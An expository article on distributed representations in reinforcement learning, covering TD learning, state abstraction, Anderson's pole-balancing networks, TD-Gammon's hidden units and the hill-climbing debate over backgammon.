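# Distributed representations in reinforcement learning: from early neural value functions to deep reinforcement learning

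## Value functions, hidden units and distributed representations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than being told the correct action, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many systems the adjustable part of the agent is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. The network turns each situation into a pattern of activity over its internal units and uses that pattern to predict future reward, choose an action, or both. The pattern is a distributed representation when each situation activates many units and each unit helps represent many situations.

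Researchers have trained networks of this sort since the 1980s. Early examples were small pole-balancing controllers. The backgammon program TD-Gammon followed in the early 1990s, and deep Q-networks learned to play Atari games from screen images in the 2010s. In each case, training determined what the internal units responded to, rather than the programmers specifying it. Finding out what the units came to represent takes separate work.

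### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot collects empty cans in an office building. At each step, its state s consists of its position, its battery charge and whether its gripper is full. It takes an action a, receives a reward r (say, 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it), and enters a new state s′. The standard mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only as far as the state records it.

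The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward ten steps after that counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy, written π, gives each action a probability in each state. The value V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q values for the best possible policy can choose the action with the highest value, but an agent with only V must also know where each action leads. Value-based methods learn values and derive actions from them. Policy-gradient methods adjust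 the action probabilities directly, though many also learn a value function.

Values at neighbouring moments constrain each other. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so averaging over what may happen gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where E stands for the expected value. For the best policy, Q obeys a similar equation with a maximum in it: Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)], the maximum running over the actions a′ available in the next state. If someone knew all the probabilities, this would be a system of equations with one unknown per state (or per state and action), and in principle a computer could solve it. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Learning from experience is the practical alternative.

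### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a correction. After each step the agent compares its old prediction with a slightly better-informed one, which contains a real reward and a prediction made one step later. The difference is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the robot values its present state at 7, receives no reward, and arrives in a state it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 7 = 2, so things have gone better than the agent predicted. The agent then changes V(s) by the error multiplied by a step size α. With α = 0.5, V(s) rises from 7 to 8. The agent can make this update right away, whereas it would have to wait until the end of the day to compare its prediction with the actual return. The drawback is that the target, r + γV(s′), includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Updating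 one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

When V comes from a formula with adjustable weights w, the update becomes

w ← w + α δ ∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) is the gradient, the list of numbers that tell how much V(s) would change with a small change in each weight. This rule treats the target as fixed. Yet V(s′) comes from the same weights, so the target shifts as soon as they do, and a true gradient of the squared error would have a second term to account for that. TD learning leaves the term out, which is why its usual name in this setting is a semi-gradient method. The omission often makes learning faster. It also forfeits the general guarantees of gradient descent, and in some settings the weights diverge, growing without limit. Even where nothing goes wrong, the network has to fit a function that keeps changing while it learns, because both the bootstrapped targets and the agent's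 policy change.

### A table, fixed features and learned features

The simplest way to represent a value function is a table with one entry per state. Updating one entry does not change the others. Tables are ideal for small problems, and most convergence proofs for TD learning concern them. But a table gives an agent no information about states it has never visited, even if they closely resemble familiar ones.

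A designer can instead describe each state by a list of features x₁(s), …, x_d(s) and let the agent learn one weight per feature:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + w_d x_d(s)

The gradient is then the feature list, so the update adds αδ times each feature to its weight. This also changes the values of other states that share those features. The crudest version puts states into groups and gives each group a single value. A textbook example has 1,000 positions in a row and a walker that jumps randomly left or right, receiving −1 for leaving at one end and +1 for leaving at the other. The true values rise in an almost straight line. With ten groups of 100 positions, the learned values form a staircase whose steps differ slightly from the plain averages of the true values, because positions the walker visits more often have more influence. In the leftmost group, it visits position 100 more than three times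 as often as position 1, so the group's value lies closer to that of position 100.

Fixed features fail when no weighting of them gives the right answer. Suppose a state is worth 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Each switch must then have a weight of 1, which makes the state with both switches on worth 2. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used this problem, called exclusive-or, to explain the purpose of hidden units in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. A hidden unit stands between input and output, and its activation is a function of the inputs. If a hidden unit comes on only when both switches are on, and has a weight of −2 to the output, the sum for that state falls to 0. Rumelhart and his co-authors point out that, for the output unit, the hidden unit is simply one more input.

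The same observation holds for a deep network with millions of weights. Write φ(s) for the list of activations in the last hidden layer when the network receives state s, and w for the weights from that layer to a linear output. Then

V(s) = φ(s)·w

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. (A constant offset fits in as a unit whose activation is always 1.) A network that outputs action values has a separate weight list for each action, Q(s,a) = φ(s)·w_a, with φ(s) common to all of them. So the last step of a deep value function is the old linear formula. What has changed is that training also shapes φ, and φ(s) is what people usually mean by the network's representation of a state.

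Backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues described, tells the hidden units how to change. It passes the output's error backwards along the connections. With a single hidden layer and the TD error in the role of the output error, the weight from input i to hidden unit j changes by

α × δ × w_j × f′ × x_i

where w_j is the unit's weight to the output, f′ is the slope of its response at its current input, and x_i is the activity of the input. A hidden unit with a large outgoing weight therefore gets a large correction, and a unit with an outgoing weight of zero gets none at all. There is no term in the expression for whether the unit matches anything a person would have a word for. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, put the general point this way: neither the input nor the desired output specifies the states of the hidden units, so the learning procedure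 must implicitly decide what they should represent. In 1986 Rumelhart and his co-authors admitted that they had no definitive answer to the question of which representations their networks actually built, and reported being surprised by some of them.

### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, set out the terms the field still uses. In a local representation, one unit stands for each thing the network has to represent. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A value table is a local representation with one unit per state.

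A two-state example shows how this affects learning. Suppose all weights start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the TD error at state A is 1. If A and B each have their own unit, so that φ(A) = (1,0) and φ(B) = (0,1), the update adds 0.5 × 1 × (1,0) to the weights. This raises V(A) to 0.5 and leaves V(B) at 0.

Now suppose the first unit is active in both states, with φ(A) = (1,1,0) and φ(B) = (1,0,1). The same update gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). V(A) is now 1.0, twice as high as before, because two active units each contribute 0.5. V(B) is 0.5 because of the shared unit, although the agent has never been to B. In general, an update at A changes the value of B by αδ times φ(A)·φ(B), the overlap between the patterns, whether or not what the agent learned at A also applies to B.

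The next updates depend on B's true value. If it is 0, the agent finds an error of −0.5 on its first visit to B, and the correction changes the weights to (0.25, 0.5, −0.25). V(B) is now right, but V(A) has fallen to 0.75. If the agent keeps alternating between the two states, with targets of 1 for A and 0 for B, the weights settle at (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and most of the credit moves to the unit that only A activates. If B's true value is also 1, the weights settle at (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the shared unit gets most of the credit.

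Hinton and colleagues used apes to illustrate the same point. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas like them, if the two have similar patterns. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections accumulate on the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes attached to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. If the other apes had liked onions too, the liking would have become attached to the shared part. When the task is only to remember unrelated facts, this spread of learning between similar patterns is harmful and is called interference. Making the patterns orthogonal, so that their overlap is zero, eliminates both interference and generalization.

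A network can respond to an error in two ways, and they have different consequences. It can change the outgoing weights, as in the example, or it can change the pattern. A change in the pattern alters which other states it resembles, and so alters how every later lesson will spread. Hinton and colleagues remarked that it is generally much harder to work out how to change a pattern than how to change the weights leading out of it. A value network trained by backpropagation does both at once: early updates at A and B help to decide how much later updates at A will affect B. (In the example's first step it would have changed only the outgoing weights, since with these at zero the hidden units receive no correction.)

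Distributed codes can also represent a position accurately with fewer units. If each unit covers its own small zone of a k-dimensional space and no zones overlap, accuracy grows only as the k-th root of the number of units. If the zones are large and overlap, a position activates many units, and the combination identifies it more precisely than any single unit could. Hinton and colleagues showed that accuracy then grows in proportion to n × r^(k−1), for n zones of radius r, so in six dimensions doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 32. They called this coarse coding. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it in the form of tile coding, which lays several offset grids over the state space and describes a state by the cell it occupies in each grid. Tile coding is distributed but designed by hand, so a distributed code need not be learned.

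According to Hinton and colleagues, coarse coding works well when the right effect for a point is roughly the average of the right effects for its neighbours. This is an important limit for value functions. The condition usually holds for positions in open space, but two positions on either side of a wall are close together on the map and may be far apart for the robot, which has to go around. Overlapping zones will blur their values together.

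The other advantage of a distributed code is that it can change gradually. In a network with a local code, representing a new concept is an all-or-nothing step that requires setting aside a new unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that if a million units each connect at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to six particular ones is one in a million. With a distributed code, small changes to many weights can split one pattern into two variants. An agent that at first treats two kinds of state alike can therefore gradually learn to distinguish them without assigning a new unit.

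A claim that a unit "represents" something depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. Hinton wrote in 1989 that "local" and "distributed" describe the relation between a network and some descriptive language, and that one can always invent another language in which the same network is local. In the example above, the code (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) is distributed if the descriptive terms are "A" and "B", but local if they are "either A or B", "A in particular" and "B in particular", because each term then has exactly one unit.

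### State abstraction

Sharing between states does no harm when the states differ only in ways that do not matter. State abstraction formalises this idea by mapping the original states onto a smaller set and treating all states mapped to the same place as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts existing definitions of state abstraction into five kinds, and a companion paper by the same researchers, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises the results. The kinds differ in what merged states must have in common, and the less they must share, the more merging is possible. In the table, "planning" means computing a policy for the merged problem with standard algorithms. Q-learning is TD learning of action values with a target that uses the maximum value over next actions.

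| What merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics: rewards and next abstract states | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under the best policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the highest-valued actions are still optimal |
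| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

A small grid world in the paper by Walsh and colleagues shows how much each kind of abstraction can discard. A state there consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and two of the actions only raise the colour or the counter. The penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value, while the penalty for raising the counter is constant. An abstraction that preserves all the optimal action values can ignore the counter but must retain the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for raising it. Raising the colour is never worthwhile, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour as well. One that preserves only the best action needs only X, but standard planning on X alone yields a policy that is suboptimal in the full problem.

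A state abstraction can preserve the best action in every state and still prevent an agent from finding it by learning values. Suppose that from a start state, "left" leads to room C and "right" leads to room D, with a reward of 1 for going right. The best action in both rooms is "exit", which earns 10 in C and nothing in D. The abstraction merges the rooms because they share a best action, and gives them a single value. Both choices at the start then appear to lead to equally good rooms, so the agent goes right for the extra reward and collects 1 instead of 10 (before discounting). The merged representation can still express the best policy, but it is too coarse for learning accurate values. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly may still work with it. A policy network can therefore sometimes discard distinctions that a value network needs, and we should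 not expect the two to learn the same features even when they play the same game equally well.

*Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) has since extended the list of properties worth preserving in a state abstraction with conditions for estimating one policy's value from data gathered by another.

Exact abstraction has nothing to merge in the many environments where no two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies abstractions that merge nearly equivalent states. A neural network's hidden layer resembles these approximate abstractions. If φ(s) and φ(s′) are identical, the network must give both states the same value, and if they are close, the values can differ by no more than the distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) times the length of w. But nobody chose the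 criterion of similarity, and it is hard to check which of the five rows, if any, a trained network satisfies. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that most aggregation methods still lack theoretical tools for establishing whether they preserve the best policy, especially when the abstraction is automatic or learned.

### Three questions about a learned feature

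Here, a feature is either a property of the state that a hidden unit responds to or a direction across several units. A claim that the can-collecting robot's network has a "low battery" feature could be right or wrong in three separate ways.

Information about the battery level is present in φ(s) if one can recover the level from it, for instance with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict the level from the activations. Presence alone is a weak finding, because a hidden layer that copied its input would contain all the same information without having abstracted anything.

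The formula V(s) = φ(s)·w shows that a layer can contain information that has no effect on the value. In the two-state example, once the weights have settled at (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), adding any multiple of the pattern (1,0,1) to the activations does not change V, because the contributions cancel. A probe could still decode a quantity stored along that direction. To find out whether the network uses the information, one has to change the activations while the network runs and see whether its predictions or actions change.

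The human label for the unit may also be wrong. Suppose that during training the robot's battery ran low only when the robot was far from the charger. "Low battery" and "far from the charger" would then fit the unit's activity equally well, so the unit may strongly affect the robot's behaviour and still be mislabelled. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that a sense of understanding a network from its individual parts "can often be illusory" when its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. A first test of the label is to drain the battery and place the robot right beside the charger.

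## The record of the first neural value functions: pole balancing and backgammon

### Samuel's list of features

Programs were learning value functions long before anyone had a good way to train a hidden layer. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that scored board positions with a weighted sum of features and learned the signs and sizes of the weights as it played. Samuel supplied the features himself, as a "redundant and incomplete list of parameters" thought to be relevant to the game. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could play better checkers than he could.

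If Samuel's list of features left out something that mattered in a certain kind of position, more play could not add it. Samuel knew of the alternative, a general-purpose net that would start with no list, but thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. In his second checkers paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which look up combinations of feature values and so can capture some interactions between them, but a person still had to think of the features. In 1986 the games researcher P. W. Frey wrote that Samuel had been disappointed not to find a mechanical way of defining features, and that nobody had found a practical one since. Tesauro quoted this passage in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, a 1991 conference paper, to announce that a backgammon network had apparently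 solved the problem.

A program may play well on its raw inputs, so skill alone cannot settle such a claim. Better evidence would be a network that does something no weighted sum of its inputs could do, along with a hidden unit that accounts for the difference. Charles Anderson had produced a small example of both a few years earlier, using a simulated pole on a cart.

### Balancing a pole

The cart runs on a track 4.8 metres long, and the pole is hinged to the top of the cart. A controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force 50 times per simulated second. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is −1 when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart reaches an end of the track, and 0 at all other times. Each trial starts from a random state and ends when either of these failures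 occurs.

Earlier learning controllers relied on a designer to divide up the states. Michie and Chambers (1968) and Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) cut the four-dimensional state space into 162 boxes and learned separately in each. A box that is too large merges states that need different pushes, while the controller has to learn the same lesson many times if the boxes are too small. Anderson's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), replaced the boxes with hidden units.

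Anderson's system had two networks, an arrangement now called an actor-critic. The evaluation network predicted future failure, so its output was a value function in the sense of the previous section, with γ = 0.9. The action network gave the probability of pushing right. He trained both with the TD error. In the action network, he multiplied this error by the difference between the push taken and its probability, so an unlikely push that turned out well changed the weights a lot. Each network had five hidden units, plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. He trained the hidden units by backpropagation, but replaced each unit's outgoing weight in the formula with its sign. A hidden unit with a tiny positive outgoing weight therefore received as large a correction as one with a huge positive weight.

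Anderson also deliberately made the task harder by shifting the inputs so that they were not centred on zero. With centred inputs, whatever a linear controller learns about a pole leaning right automatically applies, with the sign reversed, to a pole leaning left.

The figures that people usually cite come from a shorter paper of 1987. There Anderson, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, tuned the one-layer system (no hidden units) and the two-layer system separately and gave each 10 runs of 500,000 steps. Random pushing led to about 40,000 failures per run, one every 12 steps or so. The one-layer system averaged 27,000 failures and was still lasting only about 16 steps per trial at the end. The two-layer system averaged 8,000 failures and ended with trials of 120,000 steps. (At 50 steps a second that is 40 minutes, although Anderson gives it as 24.)

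In the dissertation's individual runs, which used other settings, a network could fail many times and still end up balancing well. Two of the ten two-layer runs had 23,539 and 19,401 trials, more than the 15,218 of the best one-layer run, but finished with trials of 20,328 and 14,302 steps. No one-layer run finished with a trial longer than 130 steps. Most failures happen before the network has a useful feature, so the failure count mainly reflects how long that feature took to appear. Not all two-layer runs ended in reliable balancing, as two finished with trials of only 88 and 154 steps.

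### Why the evaluation needs a new feature

Judged by its angle and angular velocity alone, the pole is about to fall when both are large and positive (it leans right and is moving right) or both are large and negative. The safest states lie in between. A good evaluation is therefore high in the middle and low at these two extremes. A weighted sum of the inputs cannot have this shape, because if it rises from one extreme to the middle, it keeps rising to the other extreme.

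One hidden unit is enough to bend the sheet. Let u stand for angle and angular velocity combined, running from −1 (falling left) through 0 (upright) to 1 (falling right). Suppose a hidden unit h is 0 at u = −1 and 1 at both u = 0 and u = 1. Then

V = 2h − u − 2

gives −1 at the left, 0 in the middle and −1 at the right. On the left half, the rise of h outweighs the falling term −u. On the right half h has stopped changing, and −u brings the value down again.

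This is a simplified version of what Anderson found when he plotted the evaluation network from one of his runs. Four of its five hidden units had much the same weights. (He later tried restarting hidden units that contributed little.) The other, Unit 3, was close to 1 in most states, dropped towards 0 as angle and angular velocity became negative, and had a large positive weight to the output. The direct connections from the inputs supplied the downward slope on the other side. In the one-layer system, the evaluation stayed almost flat, so the action network got useful information only at the moment of failure, which might come many steps after the push that caused it.

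For small angles, a linear rule is enough for the action network to choose the push. Even so, one of its hidden units came to respond almost exactly as Unit 3 of the evaluation network did. When Anderson set that unit's outgoing weight to zero and compensated with a constant, the choice of pushes changed little, so the action network, unlike the evaluation network, did not need the feature. He suspected that the feature had helped early on, before the direct connections took over its function, and an action network without hidden units did learn more slowly. But he had not followed the network's development closely enough to be sure.

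The dissertation's second task, the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, had the same division of labour between the evaluation and action networks. A system without hidden units could not learn the shortest solution, but adding them to the evaluation network alone was enough. This fits the earlier point about state abstraction, that choosing good actions can require fewer distinctions between states than estimating their values accurately.

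Anderson paraphrased the evaluation unit of the 1987 paper as a rule that if the angle and angular velocity are large, the pole is falling to the right. He added that the phrase was "simply a label created for illustration" and that the system had no concept of falling or of right. The label also fits poorly, because the unit raised the evaluation, whereas a detector of impending failure would be expected to lower it. Judging by the plots in the dissertation, "not falling to the left" describes a unit of this kind better, since it is also fully on when the pole is upright and still.

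Hand-made features still gave longer balancing times after the same amount of experience. In Anderson's comparison, the 162-box system from 1983 reached about 80,000 steps per trial after 500,000 steps of experience, against roughly 30,000 for the dissertation's hidden-unit system. The comparison favours the 1983 system because its trials always began with the pole upright at the centre of the track, but Anderson attributed the gap to the time hidden units needed to find their feature. He also expected learned features to carry over to related tasks, such as balancing the pole with a different motor pushing the cart, but wrote that there had not been time to show this.

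### Backgammon from expert examples

Backgammon is a much larger problem than pole balancing, where the network has four inputs and one can plot everything it does. Each player has 15 checkers, and the two players move in opposite directions along a track of 24 locations, called points, according to the roll of two dice. The first to remove all their checkers wins, and wins double (a gammon) if the opponent has not yet removed any. A player who lands on a single opposing checker, called a blot, sends it to the bar, from where it must start again. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, there are several hundred continuations at every turn, so searching far ahead is impractical and a program depends on evaluating positions accurately.

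Gerald Tesauro's first backgammon networks learned to judge moves from a person's scores. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored some of the legal moves. They tested the networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, and the best one won 59% of its games. The hand-made input features seemed to matter more than the hidden layer, since a network without hidden units won 50% and one given only the raw board won 41%.

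An error in Tesauro and Sejnowski's input code shows how carefully the designer had to choose features. For each location, one input unit turned on whenever a move changed the number of checkers there and left the point blocked, which covered both making a new point and adding a checker to an existing one. Making a point on location 20 is very valuable, so the unit there acquired a strong positive weight, and the network began to pile extra checkers on that point for no good reason. This is the same interference as in the earlier two-state example, because one unit was active in two situations that deserve different values. Tesauro and Sejnowski fixed this by giving each situation its own input.

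This line of work led to Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and used some hand-made features as inputs. It won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

### TD-Gammon's inputs and learning rule

For his next networks, Tesauro dropped both the expert and the features. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992), the journal version of his paper, describes an input layer of 198 units that encoded only the board. Each of the 24 locations had four units per player, for a total of 192. Three of the four marked the presence of one, two or three checkers, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. The remaining six input units encoded the numbers of checkers on the bar and off the board for each side, and whose turn it was. The inputs fed a single hidden layer of up to 40 units, or went straight to the output when there was no hidden layer.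 Four output units estimated the chances of a win and of a gammon for White and for Black.

The learning rule was TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had proposed in 1988. It extends the update of the previous section by correcting earlier predictions as well as the latest one. If Y_t is the network's output for the position at time t, the weights change by

α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × [∇Y_t + λ∇Y_{t−1} + λ²∇Y_{t−2} + …]

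The difference Y_{t+1} − Y_t is the TD error. It has no reward term because only the final result counts, and no discount factor because a late win is worth as much as an early one. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}. The step size α was 0.1. The brackets contain the gradient for the current position, ∇Y_t, and the gradients for earlier positions with shrinking weights. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the previous position gets 70% of the full correction, the one before it 49%, and a position ten moves back less than 3%.

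If the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning and then 0.60 after the next move, the error is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the program adds 0.01 times the current gradient to the weights, 0.007 times the previous one, 0.0049 times the one before that, and so on. If λ were 0, only the current position would count, as in ordinary TD learning. If λ were 1, the errors following each prediction would add up to the difference between that prediction and the final result, apart from the effect of small weight changes during the game, so the rule would amount to training every position on the outcome. With λ between these values, each error changes a hidden unit's incoming weights based on what the unit responded to both in the current position and a few moves earlier.

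The network played against itself. After each roll, the program listed the legal moves, used the network to score the resulting positions, and played the move with the best score for the side to move. The weights started out random, so early play was random too, and games could last hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Convergence proofs existed only for linear networks, and Tesauro expected these runs to provide only a baseline for more sensible methods.

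### What the raw-input networks achieved

The best of these networks, which had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool. Tesauro also trained networks with the same 198 inputs on more than 15,000 positions for which an expert had chosen the best move, and the best of those won 59.4%. When the two networks played 10,000 games against each other, the self-taught one won 55%. It also matched Neurogammon, which used hand-made features. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate human player would beat Gammontool about 60% of the time and an expert about 75%.

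These percentages do not measure how well the networks raced, because Gammontool played for both sides once they had passed each other and could no longer hit or block. Tesauro chose this procedure because the expert-trained networks had not been trained on pure races, but it also kept the self-taught network's poor racing from lowering its results. On 248 racing positions, that network chose the same move as Tesauro about 65% of the time, well below the rate for smaller networks trained only on races.

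On 500 positions with the two sides still in contact, the self-taught networks also agreed with the expert less often than the expert-trained networks did, yet they beat those networks in actual play. Agreement with an expert is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned. The expert-trained networks played a quiet, blocking style like the expert's, which led them into complicated positions that they could not evaluate. The self-taught networks tended toward running and tactical fights, and they had trained on the positions that this style produces. Their features developed from the positions reached by this one style of play, which also limits any claim about those features.

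Boyan (1992) replicated TD-Gammon's success in a master's thesis the same year, and several more programmers did so over the following decade, according to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002).

### Two hidden units, and the order of learning

Tesauro published the incoming weights of two of the 40 hidden units in the best network. Both units raise the network's estimate of Black's chances and lower its estimate of White's.

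In one of them, the weight for a black checker becomes steadily more negative as its location number increases. Black moves towards location 1, so the unit's input falls in proportion to the distance Black still has to travel. Checkers that Black has already removed raise the input, and those that White has removed lower it. Tesauro called this a race-oriented feature detector. The other unit has strong positive weights for blocked points in Black's home area and for white checkers on the bar, smaller positive weights for white blots, and negative weights for points that White holds in Black's home area. A white checker on the bar must re-enter through that area, so these are the conditions for a successful attack, and Tesauro called the unit attack-oriented.

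The labels are plausible, partly because each input weight corresponds to a specific number of checkers at a specific place. But Tesauro picked two of the 40 units and labeled them by inspection, without the probes that researchers would use today. He did not report switching either unit off to see how play changed. A strong backgammon player will also tend to see backgammon concepts in an orderly pattern of weights.

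The network has a racing unit but races badly, perhaps because knowing who is ahead is of little help in choosing a racing move. A roll of 5 and 3 usually covers eight steps whichever checkers a player moves, so the distance left is the same after nearly every legal move. The racing count matters more while the sides are still in contact and a player has to decide whether to run or stay and fight. If this explanation is right, the label "race-oriented" accurately describes what the unit measures but wrongly suggests that the network races well.

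A network without hidden units could also compute a weighted sum of distances, but *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the hidden layer came to represent something that depends on context. In the first few thousand games, the networks learned to hit, to avoid leaving blots and to make new points. A linear function of the raw inputs can express all of this. It gives holding any point, such as the 7 point, a constant value whatever the rest of the board looks like. Later the networks learned that the value of holding the 7 point varies, which only a nonlinear function can express. The point is useful as a block and a landing place early in the game, but a liability once all the other checkers are home.

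In its linear stage, the network already played better than a typical human beginner, so its later, subtler learning started from sensible games. Tesauro doubted that the same would happen in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends so much on its relation to other pieces that a linear function of the raw board might play worse than a beginner.

### Bad estimates and good moves

Tesauro could measure his backgammon networks' errors exactly in one simplified ending, where both sides have all their checkers at home and only have to remove them, because conventional programs can compute the true chances of winning there. The networks' values were off by about 10%, while the best move was often better than the alternatives by 1% or less. The networks still chose well, and those with hidden units chose better than those without.

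He illustrated the point with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. The network picks the move with the higher estimate, so if it estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843, it picks the wrong one even though both estimates are almost exactly right. Estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far off but still lead to the right choice because they put the moves in the correct order.

The explanation lies in the overlap between patterns. All the candidate positions come from the same board by moving a few checkers, so they produce similar activity in the hidden layer. In the notation of the previous section, the difference between two estimates is

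V(a) − V(b) = (φ(a) − φ(b))·w

for a linear output. Whatever the two patterns have in common drops out, along with any error that it causes. (TD-Gammon's output units squash the sum into the range from 0 to 1, which does not change the order for a single output.) Tesauro accordingly described the errors as highly correlated across the candidates. If the network overrates one of them by 0.1, it probably overrates its neighbours by about as much.

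In this ending, the network's prediction error kept falling throughout training, but its choice of moves usually got worse after some tens of thousands of games. Tesauro suggested that the test positions may have come from a different kind of play than the training positions, or that the learning rule may have been minimising the wrong quantity. In either case, an accurate value function is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong play.

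### The stronger versions had hand-made features

TD-Gammon became famous for playing at the level of world champions, which it did with networks that used hand-made features as well as raw inputs. Tesauro added these features, taken from Neurogammon, after the raw-input experiments, and stated that the enlarged networks formed the basis of version 1.0 and every later version. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, listed some of the expert concepts that the features encoded: whether a player has a prime (a wall of consecutive blocked points), the probability that a blot will be hit, and the probability of escaping from behind the opponent's barrier.

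The champion versions of Tesauro's backgammon program had more than the 198 raw inputs that some secondary accounts give them. The best network with added features in his conference paper had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights. With 198 inputs and four outputs, it would have had only about 16,000 weights, so the higher count implies roughly 300 inputs.

That network won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon, and it won 13 of 31 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie and two other leading players. Version 2.0, which also searched two moves deep, lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Human experts changed some of their opening moves because of the program's analysis.

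The improvement from 66% to 73% cannot be credited to the added features alone, since the network also had twice as many hidden units and trained on over 100,000 more games. But it does limit what one can claim about feature discovery. Tesauro (1994) reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the network reached a strong intermediate level with the raw board and a near-world-class level with the hand-crafted features.

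### Hill-climbing as a rival explanation

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair doubted that temporal-difference learning was responsible even for the intermediate level of play. They trained nearly the same network, with 197 inputs, 20 hidden units, one output and 3,980 weights, using about the simplest procedure available, without value targets, TD errors or backpropagation. All weights started at zero. In each generation, the program created a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won clearly enough, at first three games out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

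After 100,000 generations, this network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public backgammon program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network Pollack and Blair obtained won about 45%. The results depended on the schedule for making the challenger's task harder. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the original schedule, only one network was any good, but a schedule that adapted to the rate of successful challenges produced ten competitive players.

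They concluded that Tesauro's method had helped but "was not essential for its success", and attributed most of the success to backgammon itself and to self-play. The dice produce varied positions, draws are impossible, and an early mistake rarely decides the result. In their final network's games against itself, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides were in contact, so there was nearly always something to learn from the next move. Playing an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning in that range. In another experiment, self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent, whether weak or strong.

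Random changes to weights give a hidden unit no information about its errors. If they could produce a player as good as Tesauro's networks, the skill of those networks would not be evidence that his method had organised the hidden layer in any useful way. Pollack and Blair believed the two methods had reached about the same level, but nobody had tested the 1992 networks against Pubeval.

Tesauro (1998) did so in a reply in the same issue of the journal, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, with 10,000 games per test. In the table's Pubeval column, each network plays the whole game, including the race.

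| Network | Games won against Gammontool | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning, 10 hidden units | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| TD learning, 20 hidden units | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| TD learning, 40 hidden units | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units (Pollack and Blair) | not tested | about 40%, at best 45% |

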